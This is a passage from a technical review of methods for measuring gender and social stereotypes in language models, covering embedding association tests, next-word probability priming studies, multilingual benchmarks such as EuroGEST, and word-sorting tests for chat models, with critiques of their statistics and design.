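*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which takes one vector for each whole sentence and applies the WEAT formulas unchanged. Its sentences, such as "This is Amy." and "Amy is here.", have as little content as possible. They are meant to isolate what the model associates with the name itself, apart from the situations in which it usually appears.

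On the career and family test, sentence vectors made by averaging GloVe word vectors had an effect size of 1.74. The effect sizes for BERT (0.08), GPT (0.35) and ELMo (−0.38) were not significant in the stereotyped direction. At face value, the newer models were much less biased.

May and colleagues did not believe that models such as BERT and GPT were unbiased, because the models had learned from ordinary text and nobody had tried to remove bias from them. The test also gave erratic results. Mathematics against arts and science against arts are nearly the same contrast, with sets of the same size, and both gave a p-value of 0.00001 for the averaged GloVe vectors. But the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT. May and colleagues suggested that the sentence templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure of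 closeness in such models. They concluded that the test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

Tests with names like *Amy* produced significant associations more often than tests with group terms like *woman*, which is another reason to run both versions.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with real sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works like this:

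1. Collect sentences containing each test word from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the model and save the test word's vector from each one.
3. Pick one saved vector at random for every word and compute d.
4. Repeat step 3 10,000 times.
5. Average the 10,000 effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

The weight in step 5 is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, the variance within that sample and the variance between samples. The pooled effect sizes for gender were:

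| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Science and arts | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

ELMo's career and family score in the SEAT was −0.45 or −0.38, depending on whether May and colleagues used single words or sentences. Here it is 1.27, so the choice of sentences can make the model appear strongly stereotyped or slightly counter-stereotypical.

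The choice of Reddit sentences also affected the scores. When Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for all four models, BERT's career and family score fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and its science and arts score changed sign, from −0.07 to 0.17. Real sentences also contain gender cues. A comment that mentions an engineer may later call the engineer *he*, and in a model that reads in both directions, that *he* influences the vector for *engineer*.

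The CEAT's p-values are not very reliable. BERT's negligible effect size of −0.07 has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The test treats each of the 10,000 draws as a separate study, even though they all reuse the same 32 words. More draws therefore produce smaller p-values without adding evidence about other words. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws, the effect sizes changed by less than 0.1, but five results stopped being significant, including GPT-2's score for mathematics and arts. Averaging each word's measurements before testing avoids this problem, as explained in the section on effect sizes and significance.

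Guo and Caliskan also noticed that the more a model's vectors change with context, the lower its overall bias score. They suggest that vectors closely tied to their sentences encode less of the general stereotypes. Another possibility is that the test works less well on such vectors because differences between contexts obscure differences between words. The pooled scores cannot show which explanation is right.

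A model computes a vector for each word at every layer, so testers must also choose which layer to use. Mukherjee and colleagues compared nine ways of extracting vectors from BERT, plus an older method with one vector per word. BERT's entry layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its sentence, responded most to changes in the word lists. Chinese and Japanese showed a clear positive bias with vectors from BERT's deeper layers but mixed or negative results with the older method. Because the choice of vectors can change the result this much, a tester who tries several layers and reports only the most striking result can mislead readers.

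In many of these models, the vectors also point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the test, or rescaling them so that no direction dominates. This addresses one suspected cause of the erratic results, but the tester still has to choose the sentences and the layer.

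### Where the method still applies

The WEAT suits embedding models best, which are built to turn a text into a single vector. Search engines and CV-matching tools use these models to rank documents by similarity. If a recruitment tool ranks candidates by cosine similarity, the WEAT measures gender differences in the same quantity that the tool uses.

*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied the SEAT to two job-matching models. Both showed significant associations between gender and occupation, on a test of engineering and arts occupations and on the older career and family test. Changing how the model compares two texts also changed the measured associations, even though the test stayed the same. A tester should therefore use the same comparison method as the finished product.

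*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used the WEAT to support its study of chat models in recruitment. It compared 20 job postings in "agentic" language, which stresses qualities like ambition, with 20 in "communal" language, which stresses qualities like care for others. In two current embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, the agentic postings were closer to male words, relative to female words, than the communal postings were. The study rightly treats this as indirect evidence, because its main experiments used different models.

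The study also infers from the effect size that the communal postings must lie closer to female words than to male ones. That doesn't follow, because d would still be positive if both kinds of posting lay closer to male words, the agentic ones more so. Readers can check the claim against the scores of the individual postings, which the study also plots.

The WEAT is also still used to study text itself. A researcher can train simple word vectors on a collection of documents and use the test to describe the associations in it, which is close to what Caliskan and colleagues did. *BhashaKritika* (2025) used the test to check for gender, caste, religious and regional bias in artificially generated Hindi text intended as training data for language models. For this purpose it doesn't matter that modern chat models use a different kind of vector.

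A tester can still extract vectors from inside an open-weight chat model. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) applies the SEAT to sentence vectors from the final hidden layer of large language models. Its score is the difference between means, not divided by the standard deviation, so its numbers are not comparable with the values of d in this section. The Python package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes a WEAT function and demonstrates it on BERT with mathematics and art words.

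Convenience is a weak reason to use the test on a chat model, however, because predicting the next word does not require the model to compare the cosine similarities of *woman* and *engineer*. Lin and Li report that prompt-based tests predict a model's behaviour in tasks better than vector-based tests do (see the section on checking scores). The WEAT cannot be used on closed chat models. Some of the companies that make them also sell access to an embedding model, but its vectors are no substitute for the chat model's own.

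## Reading word probabilities after a priming sentence

A tester can read the probabilities a model gives to possible next words instead of comparing word vectors. If a sentence about a nurse makes *she* more likely relative to *he*, the size of the change measures how strongly the model associates nurses with *she*.

### Filling in a blank

Researchers first used this approach on BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) gave BERT sentences such as "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probabilities of *he* and *she* in the blank.

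Those probabilities are misleading on their own. As *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains, *he* may be the likelier word in any sentence, for instance because the training text mentions men more often. Kurita and colleagues therefore hid the job as well and used the result as a baseline:

association(he, programmer) = log [P(he in "___ is a programmer") / P(he in "___ is a ___")]

The bias score is the association for *he* minus the association for *she*. Suppose BERT gives *he* a probability of 0.60 and *she* 0.12 in the programmer sentence, a ratio of five to one. With the job hidden, it gives them 0.50 and 0.20, a ratio of 2.5 to one. Using natural logarithms, the associations are log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 and log(0.12/0.20) = −0.51, so the score is 0.69. This is the logarithm of 2, because *programmer* doubled the odds of *he* against *she*.

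Kurita and colleagues compared their score with the WEAT on the same BERT model:

| Test | WEAT effect size | Log-probability effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Only the effects in the right-hand column were significant at the 0.01 level. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the team used only *he*, *she*, *boys*, *girls*, *men* and *women* for the new score. They did this because many of the WEAT's gender words made the sentences ungrammatical, which lowered their probabilities. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of words and not from the switch to probabilities.

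The baseline also doesn't remove all of the skew. Kurita and colleagues scored 1,000 of the best-paid jobs on a Maryland county's payroll, and 88.5% leaned male. But 80.0% of a list of positive traits and 78.9% of a list of negative traits also leaned male. Without a set of badly paid jobs for comparison, the job result is weak evidence of a stereotype about well-paid work.

Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, builds such a comparison into every item. One item pairs "Most ___ prioritize career goals" with "Most ___ prioritize family needs". The tester subtracts the log probability of *men* in the second sentence from its log probability in the first, does the same for *women*, and then subtracts the result for *women* from the result for *men*. As in the shared subtraction, a general preference for *men* cancels out, so the test needs no separate baseline.

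Whole sentences can also specify how two ideas are related, which cosine similarity cannot do. Bao tested "are interested in" and "are good at" separately for mathematics against arts. The effect sizes, 0.48 and 0.39, did not differ significantly.

Across 12 BERT-type models, the average effect sizes were 1.02 for career against family, 0.44 for mathematics against arts and 0.32 for science against arts. These are not on the WEAT's scale, because Bao divides by a fixed 1.414, the theoretical standard deviation of the log ratios, instead of the spread of the scores in the sample. Dividing by the sample's spread would make any effect size from two words either 2 or −2. The fixed divisor also makes effect sizes easy to convert back to odds. An effect of 1.02 is a log difference of 1.44, so the odds of *men* against *women* were about four times as high in the career sentences as in the family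 ones.

For 50 occupations, the reliability of a single model's scores was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.82 for the average of all twelve models. Bao treats the models as twelve raters of the associations in English text, so disagreement between them counts as error. For someone auditing one model, the same disagreement may be a real difference between that model and the others. Bao's *FMAT*, a package for the statistics language R, runs the test on BERT-type models and was still receiving updates in 2026.

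### The cosmetics store experiment

Most current language models predict each word only from the words before it, so the prime has to come before the word being measured. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), a study of which household objects models associate with which rooms, adapted Kurita's score to fit this constraint. Its sentences stop just before the word of interest, and for the baseline, a neutral word replaces the informative one.

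Chen and colleagues use a similar design for gender. They collected 124 stereotype words and phrases, which they call concepts, mainly from the WEAT's word lists. These cover six areas: shops, jobs, activities, sports, academic subjects and life priorities. Another 21 concepts, such as *swimming* and *a coffee shop*, are neutral.

Each concept appears in a direct condition, where a person engages with it, and an indirect condition, where it is only nearby or comes up in passing. Both conditions have a control sentence without the concept.

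| Condition | Priming sentence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. | Someone shopped at some store. |
| Indirect | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. | Someone was walking down the street. |

Every area has four wordings per condition. In the other indirect wordings for shops, the person parks outside the shop, sees an online ad for it, or waits for a bus in front of it. Across all 145 concepts, this gives 1,160 priming sentences.

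The model reads one sentence, and the tester records the probabilities for the next word. Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of *She*, *she*, *Female* and *female* to get P(female), and those of the four male counterparts to get P(male). The score is the log-odds shift:

shift = log [P(female) / P(male)] after the concept − log [P(female) / P(male)] after the control

Here is an example with invented probabilities, using only *she* and *he* and the same control for both shops:

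| Sentence | P(she) | P(he) | Odds | Log odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.69 | |
| Walked past a cosmetics store | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.69 |
| Walked past a hardware store | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −1.10 | −0.41 |

The cosmetics store doubles the odds of *she*, though this only makes *she* as likely as *he*. The score measures how far a concept moves the odds, whatever the starting point. For male concepts, Chen and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. The hardware store then scores 0.41, and the average for the two shops is 0.55. If association strength is measured as log probability, the shared subtraction from the first section gives the same number, because the common control cancels.

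A drawback of logarithms is that a rise in the probability of *she* from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, if the probability of *he* stays the same. The smaller rise would hardly ever affect what the model writes.

### How large the shifts were

All four base models shifted towards the stereotype in both conditions:

| Shift | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 3.2 3B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
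|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Indirect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Indirect as a share of direct | 92% | 88% | 78% | 63% | 81% |

Priming sentences about engaging with a concept, such as shopping at a store (the direct condition), multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2 on average. Sentences about merely encountering the concept (the indirect condition) multiplied them by about 1.9. With the four models pooled, 111 of the 124 concepts shifted in the stereotyped direction in the direct condition and 119 in the indirect condition, so a few extreme concepts do not account for these averages. Both shifts were highly significant in a Wilcoxon test.

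Chen and colleagues also had nine models, including chat models, write out an answer. Each prompt contained the priming sentence, followed by either the start of a sentence, "The gender of the person is likely", or a question asking for the person's likely gender. They used a keyword search to sort the answers into female, male and neutral, and counted refusals as neutral. In the indirect condition, female concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the indirect shift was 73% as large as the direct one.

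So the effect also appears in the text that models write, but the question prompts the model to guess a gender. A model that answers "female" when asked to guess might never have mentioned gender in an ordinary conversation. The next-word probabilities don't have this weakness, because the priming sentence contains no question about gender.

### Why walking past matters

In the direct condition, a model that raises the odds of *she* after "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" may be making a reasonable statistical prediction, because most customers at these stores are probably women. Chen and colleagues regard any such prediction as biased, but a reader could disagree.

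That defence mostly fails in the indirect condition. Men and women both walk past cosmetics stores, so passing one is no evidence of a person's gender, yet the shift is four-fifths as large. A few of the indirect wordings do give some evidence of gender. For example, advertisers target people by gender, so seeing an online ad for a cosmetics store weakly suggests that the person is a woman.

The result fits a wider tendency called semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt shifts a model's output towards related ideas for no good reason. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) includes examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". For a prompt about someone who likes koalas, it gave the person's favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

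To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each with a control that left out the irrelevant concept. They checked which of the two outputs was closer in meaning to the concept. The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the output from the prompt with the concept was closer, with ties counting as half, so a model without leakage should score 50%. All 13 models scored above 50% on three measures of similarity, with rates from 61% to 86%. Human judges who did not know the purpose of the study also found leakage in the two models they checked.

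In the Llama family, the chat-trained versions generally leaked more than the base versions. Gonen and colleagues suspect that chat training rewards specific, informative answers over generic ones. Leakage also occurred in Chinese and Hebrew. They note that leakage resembles semantic priming in people, but leave the comparison for later work.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models leak because they put too much weight on building a coherent picture of one person. They used prompts about two people, like "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked well above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. A profile of Michael cannot explain this, because the prompt contains no information about what he likes.

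Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage drives this form of gender bias. They found similar patterns in the same models, which makes a common mechanism plausible. Reducing leakage in a model and checking whether the gender shift also shrank would provide stronger evidence.

### Weak points in the design

The probability results come from four base models with three to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chat models. All the gender prompts are short and in English. In a long document, many words besides the mention of the cosmetics store would also affect the probabilities.

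The controls are imperfect too. "Someone was walking down the street" mentions no shop, so it differs from "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" in more than the type of shop. The problem shows in the results for neutral concepts, which should produce no shift. In the indirect condition, they moved every model slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23. In the direct condition, the shift ranged from −0.07 to 0.48.

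The largest of these shifts, in LLaMA 3.2 3B, makes the model's female stereotypes appear far stronger than its male ones. Female concepts moved the model 1.27 towards female words, while male concepts moved it only 0.24 towards male words. Relative to the neutral concepts, those figures are 0.79 and 0.72. The error cancels in the overall average because there are about as many female concepts as male ones.

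The indirect sentences for jobs have a different flaw. If "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse" is followed by *She*, the pronoun may well refer to the friend rather than the bystander. Sentences that mention a news story or documentary about a nurse are ambiguous in the same way. For these sentences, a shift towards *she* does not show that the job influenced which pronoun the model predicts for the bystander. Recalculating the average without the jobs would show how much this matters. Shops and sports don't raise the problem because *he* and *she* wouldn't refer to them.

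### EuroGEST and other languages

EuroGEST is the broadest test of this kind for languages other than English. It extends GEST, a dataset in English and nine Slavic languages that Pikuliak, Oresko and colleagues introduced in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*. GEST covers 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men, chosen with the help of gender experts. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) used machine translation and automatic quality checks to expand GEST to English and 29 other European languages, and tested 24 models.

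EuroGEST compares the probabilities of two versions of a whole sentence. In some languages, the grammar of the sentence itself reveals the speaker's gender. In others, the test adds a tag such as "he said" or "the woman said". The masculine rate is

masculine rate = P(masculine version) / [P(masculine version) + P(feminine version)]

A rate of 0.5 means the model assigns both versions the same probability. Rowe and colleagues average the rates for each stereotype with a geometric mean, then divide the average for the male stereotypes by the average for the female ones. This ratio, the stereotype rate, is 1 for a model with no overall stereotype.

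Results for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, show why the two averages need comparing. With pronoun tags in English, its masculine rate was 0.43 for female stereotypes and 0.57 for male ones. In Swedish, the rates were 0.21 and 0.38. The rate was higher for male stereotypes in both languages, as usual, but the Swedish rate for male stereotypes could look like a reversed stereotype on its own because it is below 0.5.

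The stereotype rate is a ratio of probabilities, so it depends on which gender the tester counts. By masculine rates, Aya looks much more stereotyped in Swedish (0.38/0.21 = 1.8) than in English (0.57/0.43 = 1.3). By feminine rates, the ratio is roughly 1.3 in both languages. The difference in log odds is the same whichever gender the tester counts, about 0.84 in Swedish and 0.56 in English.

The strongest stereotypes across models and languages were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. In three models designed for European languages, three of the 16 stereotypes were neutral or reversed: that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. The stereotype that men are sexual may fail because texts often sexualise women. In Czech, all three models also reversed the stereotype that men are childish, and in Greek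 they reversed the one that women are social.

Larger models had higher stereotype rates in every family tested, and chat training did not consistently lower them. Models also tended to score higher in languages they officially supported, so a low score may only reflect poor command of the language. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about communities in the Indian state of Goa, checks for this with a language modelling score. A model scores near 100 if it reliably ranks meaningful sentences above meaningless ones, and near 50 if it does no better than chance. A bias score near chance is evidence of low bias only when the language modelling score is high.

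### Split words, templates and chat models

Models work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. If a model splits *lumberjack* into *lumber* and *jack*, the probability of the first piece also covers *lumber* and *lumberyard*. With a left-to-right model, the tester must multiply the probability of *lumber* by the probability of *jack* after *lumber*. Longer words tend to have lower probabilities, so the score again needs a baseline.

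In a BERT-type model, the visible half of a split word makes the hidden half easy to guess. *AmchiBias* uses a correction that also hides the later pieces of the same word. Bao avoids the problem by allowing only words in the model's vocabulary as answers and putting longer phrases in the surrounding sentence. Dropping words outside the vocabulary can undermine a test. When Kurita and colleagues limited a test of racial bias to BERT's vocabulary, only five of the African American names remained, and a previously significant result disappeared.

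Even a short word like *she* can have several tokens, because many models have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. Chen and colleagues add the probabilities of both forms. A tester who looks up only one may miss most of the probability.

Templates need as much care as words. In French, EuroGEST's masculine tag *dit l'homme* contains an apostrophe and a shortened article, while the feminine tag *dit la femme* has neither. This difference may lower the probability of the masculine version for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. French and Russian sentences that showed gender through their own grammar had much higher masculine rates than sentences with added tags. Using several templates and reporting the results for each is safest, since an average can hide a template that gives unusual results.

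Chen and colleagues found that models with chat training gave *She* and *He* negligible probability right after the priming sentence, probably because these models assign most of the probability to a marker that ends the user's turn or begins a reply. The ratio of two such small probabilities is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to what the model would write. Testers can avoid this problem by using the base version, but they then miss whatever chat training changed. Comparing whole sentences, as in EuroGEST, works on chat models with open weights, but it still measures the probability a model assigns to a text, not how it answers a user.

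The other option is to ask the model directly, as GenderBench's *Gest* does by turning GEST's 3,566 English statements into multiple-choice questions. A chat model assigns each statement to a man or a woman. This needs no access to probabilities, but a single answer does not show whether the model leaned 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

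## Asking a chat model to sort words

GenderBench prompts cover one statement at a time, while the LLM Word Association Test gives a chat model a whole list of words to divide between two names. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test for chat models that handle direct questions about stereotypes well and whose developers don't release word vectors or probabilities.

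### The prompt and the score

The prompt lists stereotype words in random order, with instructions to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word and to add no other text. Half the words come from a female set and half from a male set. In the career test, the female set is *home*, *parents*, *children*, *family*, *marriage*, *wedding* and *relatives*, and the male set is *management*, *professional*, *corporation*, *salary*, *office*, *business* and *career*.

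The score adds up the share of each set that the model assigned in line with the stereotype, then subtracts 1:

score = (share of male set given to Ben) + (share of female set given to Julia) − 1

Suppose a list has eight career words and eight family words. The model gives Ben seven of the career words and Julia six of the family words. The score is 7/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.625. A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, −1 means every word went against it, and 0 means there was no stereotyped pattern. The score is the shared subtraction from the first section, with the choice rate as the association strength.

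If the model gives every word to Julia, the score is 0/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 0. An even split gets the same score, because the subtraction cancels the skew toward one name.

Anyone who reuses the test should check which formula their code follows. Bai and colleagues' printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, while their worked example divides by the size of each set, as above. In the example with Ben and Julia, the printed formula gives almost the same score, 7/9 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.635. But if Julia gets every word, Ben's share becomes 0/0. The highest scores in the published tables are 0.997 and 0.998 instead of 1, which is what you get by adding 0.01 to each denominator, presumably to avoid dividing by zero. With that fix, the printed formula gives about −0.5 when one name gets every word, which would look counter-stereotypical; dividing by set size avoids this.

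One list is weak evidence. In one example, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to *girl* and five of seven sciences to *boy*, for a score of 0.43. Assigning the 14 words by coin toss would give a score at least that high about 9% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore ran each test 50 times per model and wording, and averaged the scores. They describe GPT-4 in this example as 250% more likely to link science with boys than with girls, but five against two is 2.5 times as likely, or 150% more.

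### What Bai and colleagues found

The team tested eight chat models on 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age and disability. They used three wordings of the instruction, plus a version in which GPT-4 had replaced the stereotype words with synonyms, and ran 33,600 prompts in total between March and May 2024. They reported a consistent bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, all except those about Asian and Hispanic names. The bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. Effects were strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion.

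One of the four gender tests compares gay with straight people, so only three are about women and men. The career test uses names. The science test uses words like *girl* and *uncle*, and contrasts sciences with humanities. The power test uses names again, with only four words per set: *command*, *confident*, *dominant* and *strong* against *follow*, *submissive*, *timid* and *weak*. An earlier version of the article, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, lists the scores for each model. With the main wording they were:

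| Model | Career | Science | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4 and the two Claude models sorted the career words almost entirely by stereotype, while all three Llama models scored close to zero. For the science stereotype, the confidence intervals for Alpaca and the two smaller Llama models include zero with this wording, although the article says the stereotype appeared in all eight models "without exception".

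Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to retain associations that alignment training removes from smaller ones. A simpler explanation is that small models are worse at the task. A model that fails to follow a 14-word list, or writes the same name after every word, will score near zero whatever it has learned about women and men.

These results contrast sharply with GPT-4's results on older tests of bias. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), asks questions about people in short scenarios, some of which don't give enough information to answer. On those, GPT-4 correctly chose the "not enough info" option 98% of the time, and 99.8% of the time for questions about gender. In a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, it said yes about equally often for women (90.3%), men (89.5%) and non-binary people (90.0%). It also disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at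 managing people".

Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 check its own answers for things like harassment, hate and violence, and it flagged none from the career, science and power tests. They take this as a failure to notice bias, but a list with *wedding* next to *Julia* contains none of the things the check looked for.

### Wording, order and refusals

Scores depend heavily on the exact instruction. The main wording is to "pick a word" for each item, and the two alternatives are to "assign" one of the two names or to "choose between" them. With the same stereotype words, Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 0.04, 0.38 and 0.65 respectively on the career test, so someone who tried only the first wording would have called the model unbiased. The average across all eight models was 0.36, 0.44 and 0.54.

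Synonyms made an even bigger difference. With words such as *matrimony*, *kinfolk*, *commerce* and *enterprise*, the average career score fell to 0.14, and GPT-4's fell from 0.76 to 0.17. If the test measured a general link between men and careers, replacing *business* with *commerce* shouldn't matter so much. GPT-4 may have learned the career test's particular words, which psychologists have used for decades, or the rarer synonyms may have weaker associations with either gender. The science and power scores changed much less on average.

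Order matters too, because a model may favour the first name in the prompt or alternate between the names as it goes down the list. If a tester listed family and career words in turn, a model that alternated would score 1 or −1 without any stereotype. Bai and colleagues shuffle the words and the names on every run, so these effects average out. But they also draw the two gender words independently, which can mix gender with age, as in one prompt that compared an uncle with a daughter.

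Refusals are a less visible problem. The article says that models refused none of the word-sorting prompts, but the tables in the earlier version have some blank cells, described as refusals. The averages in those tables are correct only if each blank counts as zero, which treats a refusal as an unbiased answer. With one wording of the power test, for example, Llama 2 Chat 7B has no score and the other seven models average 0.44, but the published average for all eight is 0.38. It's better to leave refusals out of the score and report how many there were.

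Translating the test changes all of its wording. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* ran the test on GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, with 50 runs per stereotype. Age had the highest scores, above 0.75 in every language. Gender scores were fairly low, and the French score was below 0.1. On BBQ, by contrast, gender showed the most bias of the study's five topics and age the least.

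Translation and averaging may both have lowered GPT-4's gender scores in French, so the scores are not good evidence that it has hardly any gender stereotypes in that language. DeepL, a translation program, translated the prompts and word lists, and the study describes no correction by native speakers. Such corrections changed some WEAT results in the work of Mukherjee and colleagues. The study also included a test of gay and straight people, which Bai and colleagues count towards gender. GPT-4 tended to score below zero on this test in English because it gave gay people the more positive words. If the study counts the test towards gender too, it pulls the average down. Separate scores for career, science and power are more informative than the average.

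### From sorting words to making decisions

Sorting words is harmless in itself, so Bai and colleagues added a second task, the LLM Relative Decision Test. For the career stereotype, the model first writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben. It then chooses who should lead each of two workshops the couple is running, one on a family word such as *wedding* and one on a career word such as *management*. In the science version, two family members each take an online class. In the power version, one colleague becomes the leader of a project and the other takes a role such as supporter.

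The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. Across the eight models, it was 0.74 for career, 0.67 for science and 0.63 for power. With new scenarios, the career and science scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.71, but the power score fell to 0.48 in one of the two new sets. Models refused about 20% of decision prompts across all 21 stereotypes.

GPT-4's explanations show how bias can enter its decisions. In one answer, it recommended that Julia lead the workshop on *home* because of her "interest and expertise in home management", but GPT-4 had written the profile that gave her this expertise. The decision is reasonable given the profiles, so the stereotype may lie mostly in how GPT-4 wrote them. A tester could separate bias in the profiles from bias in the decision by supplying the profiles and swapping the names.

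To test whether word sorting predicts decisions, the team had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt and fitted a logistic regression to 617 such prompts, covering all the stereotypes. The word score predicted decisions, but only loosely. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. (The article calls this the "chance", but logistic regression gives odds.) The fitted model predicts a stereotyped decision 61% of the time even when the word score is 0, and 81% of the time when it is 1.

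The word score predicted decisions better than a test based on word vectors. On a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the overall average, the word score reached 0.097 and the vector score 0.015. The vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model because GPT-4's own are not public, which put the vector test at a disadvantage. The team later repeated the analysis on Llama 3 8B, whose vectors are available, and the word score again predicted decisions better.

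The design probably makes the link between the word test and the decisions look stronger than it is. GPT-4's sorted list was already in the conversation when it chose a workshop leader, and a model that has just written *Ben* after *management* may stay consistent with that pairing. The workshop topics also reuse the stereotype words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this close match may limit how much the results show about real decisions. When the two tasks ran separately, the average scores didn't always change together. Using synonyms cut the average career score on the word test from 0.36 to 0.14, but the decision score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

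### Does a forced choice invite the stereotype?

The main objection to the test is that it has no neutral option, so a model that has to write *Julia* or *Ben* after *wedding* can't answer "either". The prompt gives no purpose for the sorting, and the only obvious pattern in the two lists is the stereotype. A person who got the same instructions on a worksheet might well assume the stereotyped answer was intended and give it without believing the stereotype.

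*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) provides some support for this reading. Hills gave ChatGPT the career test with the names Sara and John, and it sorted all 14 words by stereotype. When Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT replied that the right assignment depended on criteria the prompt hadn't specified, and that it had followed traditional gender roles. More than ten repetitions gave similar results, as did three other models. The replies show that the model can identify the stereotype as one possible reading of an unclear instruction. They aren't strong evidence about why it sorted the words as it did, because the follow-up question encourages the model to express doubt and a model's account of its own output can be wrong.

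Bai and colleagues come closest to a reply when they say that the scores predict decisions and that the test is meant as a first indicator of where to look for problems. They also say that a score of zero isn't necessarily desirable, because a model needs to know about stereotypes to recognise them. The reply is limited because the decision task is also a forced choice, and the same habit of guessing the intended answer could produce both results.

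Their own variation on the decision task is more informative. GPT-4 wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no to one suggestion, so it could say yes to every suggestion for everyone. It said yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100%. Some bias remained, but much less than when GPT-4 had to choose between two people.

The forced choice seems to account for much of the effect. Which way a model leans still matters, because some real decisions are forced choices, such as when an employer has two candidates for one vacancy. But a high score is poor evidence that a model would bring up the stereotype unprompted. A simple check would be to add *either* as a third option and see how many words the model still assigns to one name.

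### A version with right answers

Another way around the objection is to give the model a sorting rule, as the Implicit Association Test does for people. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) did this with three models in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. In each trial, the model sees one word and two pairs of categories, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and must pick the pair the word belongs to. For a career word, the right answer is the pair with Career in it. In half the trials the pairs follow the stereotype, and in the other half they are switched, so that Career appears with Female. The word's category doesn't change, so a model that follows only the rule will do equally well in both halves.

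A model that makes more mistakes when the pairs are switched shows associative interference, meaning that a stereotyped link has got in the way of the rule. Cohen and Kincaid measure it as

ΔP = P(correct, stereotyped pairs) − P(correct, switched pairs)

They calculate ΔP in two stages. The first estimates how often each model gives a usable answer, and the second estimates ΔP from the usable answers only. If a model refused 8 of 80 trials with switched pairs and got everything else right, counting refusals as mistakes would give a ΔP of 0.10, even though the model never sorted a word wrongly. Both stages also allow for some words being harder than others.

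In practice refusals made little difference, because all three models gave usable answers more than 98% of the time. The estimates of ΔP, with 95% credible intervals where the effect was distinguishable from zero, were:

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
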